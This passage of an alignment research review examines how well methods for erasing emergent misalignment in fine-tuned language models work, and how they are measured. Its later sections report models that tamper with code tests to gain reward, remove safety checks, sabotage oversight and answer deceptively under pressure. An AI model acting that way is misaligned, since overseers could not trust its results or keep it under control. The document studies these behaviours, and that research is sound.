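| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Penalty on 20 latents, λ = 13,000 | Incoherent answers | – | 2.72 points more | – |
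| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Same | Narrow-task performance | – | 4.14% lower | – |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Penalty on 20 latents, λ = 100,000 | Incoherent answers | – | 12% | – |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Misalignment direction projected out during training | Insecure code | – | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Persona vector ablated at every layer of a finished model | Coherent prose answers | About 75% | 26% | – |

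### Why the loss of the narrow task is hard to interpret

Nadaf decided in advance that the projected model's performance on its narrow task, giving bad financial advice, should fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The rate of bad advice fell by 90 points, to zero, so the projection failed that test, although it prevented misalignment completely.

Both results depend on the judge's alignment score, so they are not independent. Nadaf measured the narrow task by reusing answers from the misalignment evaluation instead of writing a separate test of financial advice. Coherent answers about finance count as bad advice if their alignment score is below 50. Answers on other subjects count toward the misalignment rate if they score below 30.

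If an intervention raised the alignment score of every answer to 90, both rates would fall to zero, whatever the model could still do. The rule is reversed for a model trained on good medical advice. An answer then counts as keeping the task if it scores at least 50, so the same intervention would give that model a perfect result. Nadaf found this pattern. The model trained on good medical advice kept its task at a rate of 1.000 under the projection, but this can't show that the projection spares harmless skills. The figure also rests on only 39 answers, and the original model could presumably give good medical advice before fine-tuning.

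The collapse to zero is still informative because the measure could have detected a selective intervention, which would have left the scores of financial answers low while raising the others. The projected model evidently stopped giving bad financial advice, but it also talked about finance less. Of 2,100 answers, 236 were coherent and about finance, compared with 824 from the ordinary fine-tuned model and 781 from the model trained with a random projection. The projection may therefore have kept the model from learning the training data's subject matter as well as its harmfulness.

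Nadaf calls this problem a capability confound. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that has lost a misaligned disposition from one that can no longer represent a bad character. Nadaf also suggests that reckless financial advice is part of the broader disposition, so intervening on their shared structure could not remove one without the other.

The penalty on latents reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average, while narrow-task performance fell by only 4.14% in relative terms. This is evidence that broad misalignment can be separated from learning the narrow task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that the final training loss on the financial data rose only modestly as they strengthened the penalty. Training loss directly measures how well the model learned the data, which an alignment score does not, so measuring it for the projection would help to interpret those results too. However,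 the separation did not last when training continued.

The 4.14% figure is imprecise. Each domain had only 30 to 100 held-out examples for testing the narrow task, so a loss of this size is at most about four answers per domain, though the average covers six domains and two training runs. Another set of latents reduced misalignment by 97.71% and increased narrow-task performance by 40.37%. For the average gain to be that large, ordinary fine-tuning must have given the intended bad advice in at most 71% of test answers in at least one domain. A small absolute change is a large relative change when the starting rate is low, so performance in each domain would be more useful than an average of relative changes.

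### Did the projected coding model keep its skill?

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that projecting out a misalignment direction during training preserved the narrow coding task. In their test, 8.0% of the projected model's code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for a model trained with a random direction projected out. The difference is small, but it doesn't show that either model learned the task.

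They plot these results next to a test of inoculation, in which the insecure share of coherent code fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, and they describe that fall as a reduction in the narrow behaviour. If both pairs of figures come from the same test, the projected model wrote less insecure code than the inoculated one, and projecting out a random direction also removed almost two thirds of the behaviour. If the tests differ, the projection result has no baseline from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

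A rate near 10% is also weak evidence of training on insecure code. At the end of training, Drake and Eberstadt's measure of insecure code was 10.8% for a model fully fine-tuned on insecure code and 9.7% for one fully fine-tuned on secure code. Both were trained with a different method from the projected model, but the comparison shows that a model can reach this rate without learning to write insecure code.

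Inoculation had a clearer benefit. It raised the share of coherent code from 65.2% to 87.1%, and two repeat runs showed similar gains. A smaller share of the code was also insecure. Developers would usually welcome both changes, but the drop in insecure code would count as a loss if the experiment treated writing such code as the skill to preserve.

### Coherence does not measure usefulness

A rise in coherence can mean that a model has learned less from its fine-tuning data. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on insecure code with a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values:

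| Strength of the penalty | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 9.9% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0% |

The penalty probably improved coherence by keeping the model close to its original state. Projection may have done the same for Nadaf's model, whose coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Its average alignment score was about 93, close to the 95 that the original model received when Nadaf added a small random vector to its activations. Because coherence rose, the model can't have avoided misaligned answers by producing nonsense, but the rise doesn't show that the model could learn a new task with the projection in place.

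Stronger interventions can also reduce coherence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that a penalty of λ = 1,000 cut misalignment on the financial data from 40% to 21% with negligible incoherence. At λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent and therefore unusable. Incoherence can't explain most of this improvement, because even if the 2.8% is a share of all answers, only about 3.2% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

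Freezing the layers after the penalised one prevented most of this damage, so some of it probably comes from later layers adapting around the penalty. Freezing them might make other tasks harder to learn, although it did not noticeably reduce performance on the financial task.

Ablating a direction at every layer of a finished model also reduces coherence, and the size of the loss seems to depend on the direction. Drake and Eberstadt report some loss from ablating the medical model's own misalignment direction, but describe ablating the persona vector as far more destructive. With the persona vector ablated, the model gave about a third as many coherent prose answers as it did without ablation.

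Both edits remove one dimension per layer, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the difference. The persona vector may overlap more with features needed for ordinary writing. A control that removes an equal share of the activations at each layer would show whether the damage comes from removing the persona or from the size of the edit.

### Playing a bad character on request

Nadaf tested whether a model can still portray bad characters, using 120 prompts that asked for villain dialogue, explanations of malware or critiques of code. Each prompt had two prewritten answers of similar length, one that competently did what the prompt asked and one that refused or went off track. The in-character margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

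Blocking fine-tuning from changing weights within the eight-dimensional subspace of misaligned models' weight changes lowered the in-character margin from 9.31 to 3.50 nats. Blocking a random subspace of equal rank left the margin at 9.56 nats. The loss is therefore specific to the directions in which misaligned models' weights change, not a general effect of restricting the weights.

A margin of 9.31 nats means the in-character answer is typically about 11,000 times as probable as the alternative (e^9.31), and a margin of 3.50 nats means it is about 33 times as probable. The in-character answer is therefore still more probable on average in the constrained model, and sampled answers might change much less than the margins suggest. Averages can also hide prompts on which the alternative has become more probable.

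The constraint did little to reduce broad misalignment. It lowered the margin for broadly misaligned answers by less than a tenth as much as it lowered the margin on prompts that ask for a bad character. This comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts start from very different margins. Both margins also rise when text from a bad character becomes more likely, so an intervention that makes all such text less likely will lower both. The experiment does not show that the constraint can lower one without the other.

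Nadaf planned, but did not run, a weaker version that would remove only four fifths of the blocked component. If it reduced misalignment while leaving the in-character margin near 9.31, the two effects would be separable. If misalignment and the margin fell in proportion, the constraint would probably be suppressing bad characters in general.

The comparison also needs the original model, because every model in this experiment had been fine-tuned on bad financial advice, which might itself have raised the in-character margin. Part of the fall to 3.50 could be a return towards the original model's level rather than damage. The judge's average coherence score barely changed under the constraint, from 86.3 to 86.9, so a test of coherence alone would not have detected the shift.

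Nadaf did not run the in-character test on the model trained with the persona subspace projected out of its activations. This is a major gap, because that intervention prevented all the measured misalignment. The test would help to show whether the intervention did so by removing the model's capacity to represent bad characters. If the model could still write a convincing villain when asked, it would have kept that capacity.

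### Losing sensitivity to context

Removing a behaviour can also train a model to ignore the situation that triggers it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied models that can state a fact correctly but misstate it under pressure. For example, a model answers a trivia question correctly when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user's wrong answer if the system prompt includes an instruction to please the user.

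One method of unlearning this behaviour trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it does without pressure. For a question x, let c⁺ be the context with pressure and c⁻ the neutral context. The method brings the new model's distribution of responses close to the original model's:

p_new(response | x, c⁺) ≈ p_original(response | x, c⁻)

The target responses include written reasoning that the original model produced without being given the pressure, so the reasoning never mentions it. The new model can imitate this reasoning by learning to ignore the system prompt altogether.

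In two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, this method removed almost all the deception, but it caused what Tang and Khanna call "context blindness". The models became worse at following harmless instructions in the system prompt and at keeping secrets when they were supposed to. They also stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning, which could deprive a monitor of useful evidence. By Tang and Khanna's measure, the models kept only about a third of what they should have retained.

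Neither the deception rate nor standard capability benchmarks would reveal this failure. A model can answer every exam question correctly while ignoring an instruction to answer in French or to keep a password secret. These benchmarks usually test knowledge and reasoning, and rarely check whether the model still uses the part of its input that the intervention targeted.

Tang and Khanna largely avoided the problem by changing the training data. They added a short passage to the target reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to let it affect the answer. They also trained the model on its own earlier responses to harmless system prompts, such as requests to use a format or play a character. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models followed system prompts about as well as before. Making the removal more resistant to further training brought back some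 of the problem, because the resulting models used context less.

This method is fine-tuning, not linear erasure, and it targets deception instead of emergent misalignment. But projection could plausibly cause a similar problem. Nadaf found the persona subspace by changing how the system prompt describes the writer, so the subspace contains information a model may need when an operator legitimately assigns it a character. Ablating the subspace during use would keep some of this information from reaching later layers. Projecting it out only during training would leave the information available afterwards, but the model might have learned to rely on it less.

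A suitable test would give the original model and the erased model the same harmless system prompts, each specifying a character, a format or a secret, and compare their responses. The test should include characters who are careless or unpleasant but not dangerous, because these may be closest to the erased directions. Narrow unlearning can itself cause emergent misalignment, for example when a model is trained to stop refusing requests in a single domain.

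### General ability and the missing benchmarks

Researchers often check for general damage with benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For emergent misalignment, the evidence consists mostly of narrower measures:

- **Nadaf** did not run a general capability evaluation on the model trained with the projection. For one edit to finished weights, Nadaf reports a perplexity of 17.3 on held-out text but no matching figure for the original model.
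- **Drake and Eberstadt** measured capability through the coherence of code and related coding measures. They write that a broader benchmark of harmless tasks would strengthen their claim that inoculation preserves ability.
- **Ustaomeroglu and Qu** base their main claims about quality on incoherence, refusals, training loss and the ability to give the intended bad advice. These measures do not test reasoning or factual knowledge directly.

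Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 17.3 corresponds to choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens. Judging whether the edit caused damage requires the original model's perplexity on the same text. An increase from 17.1 to 17.3 would mean the edit barely affected text prediction, while an increase from 9 would mean severe damage.

Such comparisons are necessary because other kinds of erasure have caused damage that probe scores alone would not have revealed. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer greatly increased language models' text-prediction loss, and Simai and colleagues' nonlinear eraser left Qwen2.5-7B unable to produce usable text.

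Erasing misalignment directions may do much less damage, but only benchmarks can show whether it does. The results should include scores for the original model, the ordinary fine-tuned model and a random control, because fine-tuning on bad data may itself lower scores. A model with these directions erased could then score higher than the ordinary fine-tuned model but lower than the original.

### What a benign task would show

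Ustaomeroglu and Qu require their model to give bad advice in one domain and good advice everywhere else. This is a demanding test of selectivity, and passing it shows that an intervention can stop harmful behaviour from spreading. It is a strange test of capability, though, because a developer would rarely want to release a model that behaves this way. They would have little reason to reject an eraser for also stopping bad financial advice.

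The more realistic case is a useful dataset with some harmful examples. A company might fine-tune a model on support conversations to teach it about a new product, without realising that some answers contain dangerous advice. The company would want the model to learn the product facts but not the dangerous advice or the broader misalignment.

An experiment could reproduce this by mixing harmful advice with examples of a harmless skill that the original model lacks, such as recalling a fictional product catalogue or using an unfamiliar data format. A program should be able to check the answers, so that the skill's score does not depend on a judge's view of alignment. Giving good medical advice would be a poor choice of skill, because the original model can already do it.

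The experimenter would then train one model normally, one with the misalignment directions projected out, and one with an equal share of the activations projected out along a random subspace. If only the misalignment projection prevented broad misalignment and all three models learned the catalogue, the projection would be selective in the way a developer needs. If the model with the misalignment projection failed to learn the catalogue, the projection would probably be blocking learning in general, and the absence of misalignment would be much weaker evidence of selectivity.

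A partial version of this test is already possible with insecure code, since the same training answers teach both programming and bad security. An experimenter could test whether the model's code works and separately check it for vulnerabilities. Working code with fewer vulnerabilities would then count as a success, whereas a test that requires the model to keep writing insecure code would count it as lost capability.

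## How far results on small test models extend

Most of the evidence on erasing emergent misalignment comes from a few open-weight models, many from the Qwen2.5 family, that researchers deliberately made misaligned. The results may not carry over to other models, because the same training data affects some of them much more and others hardly at all. Even in the models tested, a misalignment rate of zero doesn't rule out rare failures or harms that the standard questions don't detect. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more deceptive without making it broadly malicious, a case the erasure experiments did not cover.

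### What zero misaligned answers can show

When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace during training, none of the finished models' 2,100 answers were misaligned. If each answer independently had a probability p of being misaligned, the chance of seeing none in n answers would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound would be 0.14% if the 2,100 answers were independent, but they came from only 83 questions. Across three training runs, there were 150 answers to each of the eight standard questions and 12 to each of the other 75. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so each repeat adds less information than an answer to a new question would.

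Suppose a model always gives a misaligned answer to 2% of possible questions and never to the rest. A random set of 83 questions would miss all the bad ones 19% of the time (0.98⁸³), and asking the same questions again would never reveal the problem. In this extreme case, 2,100 answers provide no more information than 83, and the upper bound rises from 3/2,100 (0.14%) to 3/83 (3.6%). The right bound for Nadaf's result lies between these two figures, so Nadaf treats the question as the unit of analysis. The ordinary fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to only 58 of the 83 questions, so a zero on the other 25 is not evidence that the projection helped.

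The problem is worse with fewer questions. Drake and Eberstadt's inoculated models gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts per run, which would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the misalignment rate if the answers were independent. But the attempts covered only eight questions, and if answers to the same question always agreed, the bound would be 31%. Real answers to the same question vary more than that, but the gap between the two bounds shows that eight questions provide little evidence about a model's general behaviour.

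Results also vary between training runs. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA five times. Four runs produced misalignment, but the fifth gave 0.12% misaligned answers, the same as its secure-code control. An intervention tested only in a run like the fifth would seem to work even if it did nothing. By the exact formula above, a method that succeeds in three out of three runs could still have a failure rate of up to 63%.

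Finding zero misaligned answers after an intervention is even less informative when the starting rate is low. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned insecure-code models gave 0.34% misaligned answers without any intervention. A model with that rate would give no misaligned answers in 400 independent attempts about a quarter of the time.

### Scores close to the threshold

The misalignment rate also depends on how the judge's scores fall around the cutoff of 30. The judge gave the 2,100 answers from Nadaf's ordinary fine-tuned models only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. A score of 20 counts as misaligned but 30 does not, so an intervention that made answers only slightly milder could remove most of the measured misalignment.

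Projection during training raised the average alignment score by 59 points, so it did much more than move answers just across the cutoff. Smaller effects are harder to interpret. Under inference-time projection, the misalignment rate dropped from 27.9% to 17.7%, but part of that drop could come from answers that were already close to the cutoff and moved only slightly. Reporting the average score as well as the rate would help to rule this out.

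The misalignment rate also depends on how answers are averaged and which ones are included. The same 700 answers from Nadaf's injection experiment give a rate of 45.4%, 50.4% or 58.3%. The lowest figure averages over questions and leaves out answers on subjects close to the training data. Weighting every answer equally gives 50.4%, and including the answers on those subjects gives 58.3%. Two papers could therefore report rates about 13 points apart even if their models behaved identically.

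### A benchmark for eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight misaligned behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. They applied it to eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following to check whether a model had simply become less capable.

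For each behaviour, the benchmark measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration fine-tuning used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model's deception rate rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Deception shift | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
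| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The control models showed almost no shift, so the harmful answers caused the change, not the prompts or fine-tuning in general. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost capability, since a less capable model gives more wrong answers. The deception figures look large partly because the original models scored between 46% and 70% on that test. For Gemma-4-31B, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Each model was fine-tuned only once per dataset, so the ranking might change with other training seeds.

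The usual eight questions measure the overall size of the change fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), but they are much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times the level expected from measurement noise.

Insecure code, one of the main datasets for testing erasure, scored 0.00 on the eight questions when averaged over these models, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. An eraser could therefore appear unnecessary or completely successful on those questions while a harmful change remained. Running the benchmark on Nadaf's projected models would show whether their zero score also holds for deception and discrimination.

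### Answer length and apparent immunity

A superficial feature of the training data can also create a misleading result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The safe phase reduced misalignment sharply within 40 examples, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers, generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

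Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggested. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the new safe answers, not in the datasets that other researchers used to cause misalignment. On this view, the correction undermines the apparent immunity but not the original finding of emergent misalignment.

Nadaf is right about the scope, because the first round of risky advice made the model misaligned before it was trained on any safe answers. But the result does affect comparisons between erasure and benign fine-tuning. If the benign answers are unusually long, a model repaired by fine-tuning may look more durable than it is, and erasure may look worse by comparison.

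### Model family, size and fine-tuning method

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two training seeds. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as misaligned if its completions scored significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds. Three more models met it with one seed. By contrast, fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned all 12.

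Larger models tended to become more misaligned when trained on insecure code (r = 0.67), but the models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of this correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Size is also hard to separate from model family and from the training a model received before release. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models that shifted least in the Domingues study, has an unusual architecture in which LoRA reached the attention weights of only 16 of 64 layers. Its apparent resistance may therefore be due more to LoRA's limited reach than to the model itself.

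The fine-tuning method can matter as much as the model. Drake and Eberstadt first compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code using different learning rates and software, so they repeated the comparison with the same script and learning rate. The gap remained, with 3.50% of answers misaligned after LoRA and 0.12% after full fine-tuning. Even LoRA had little effect on the smaller 7B and 14B models in the same family, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank they tried. Neither method is safe in general, though, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made more than a fifth of the 32B model's answers misaligned.

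These differences limit what we can predict from the erasure results. The projection experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently caused misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters. A larger model might represent misalignment along more directions, or along cleaner ones that are easier to remove, and we can't tell which from experiments on small models.

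Misalignment also depends on how thoroughly a model learns its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased as training loss fell in most of the cases they examined. With risky financial advice as the training data, none of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. An intervention that merely slows learning would therefore reduce misalignment without being selective. To rule this out, an experimenter could compare the erased model with one trained without erasure and stopped at the same training loss.

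Stopping training early is a simple alternative to erasure. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment from insecure code in seven training runs. In five of these, they could stop before the misalignment became statistically detectable and still keep at least 90% of the coding task. This did not work for bad medical advice, which caused broad misalignment much earlier in training. Early stopping was also less reliable under adversarial prompts, where the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Erasure would therefore be most valuable for data like the medical advice, where early stopping fails.

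### Misalignment from ordinary training data

Deliberately harmful datasets are convenient for experiments, but developers are more likely to have datasets with some accidental errors. Drake and Eberstadt report that when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, about 75% of the examples had to be bad to cause emergent misalignment with code, but about 25% with health advice.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally flawed human writing, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths problems. Some models gave misaligned answers, but these models also became incoherent. Among models with few incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona latent was not very active, which suggests that this was a different problem from emergent misalignment.

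Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on human answers to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused more, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which harmful content can't easily explain. Training on text unlike the models' own writing may have weakened their earlier safety training, in which case erasing a persona direction might not help.

### Misalignment from reinforcement learning

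In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini this way, with graders that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in many of these domains, even though its training included no harmful answers written by someone else. A version without safety training became much more misaligned. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This supports the idea that training can draw on a character the model already represents, but the graders were still designed to reward bad answers.

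Reward hacking is a more realistic case. It occurs when a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests for its code because a weak grader did not detect the tampering. By the end of training, the model tampered about 80% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of similar cheating.

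Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but other tests showed harmful changes. Compared with versions that didn't cheat, both models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks when doing so helped them reach a goal. GPT-4o, but not o3-mini, also invented more answers about events after its training data ended.

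This pattern may not hold for all reward hacking. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking in production reinforcement learning did cause emergent misalignment. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the evaluation.

The important question for erasure is whether the same directions are responsible. The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its control, but less active than in broadly misaligned models. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but did not increase false answers to questions that required tools. Steering towards either a latent for deception or one for descriptions of crimes increased all three behaviors.

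An eraser aimed only at the toxic persona could therefore leave some of the deception. The usual method of finding a direction, which averages over misaligned answers to the standard questions, would also fail on these models because they gave no such answers. A developer would need examples of deception and sabotage instead, and would need to test whether removing the directions found from them stops the behaviour. The projection and penalty experiments did not test this, since they all used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers.
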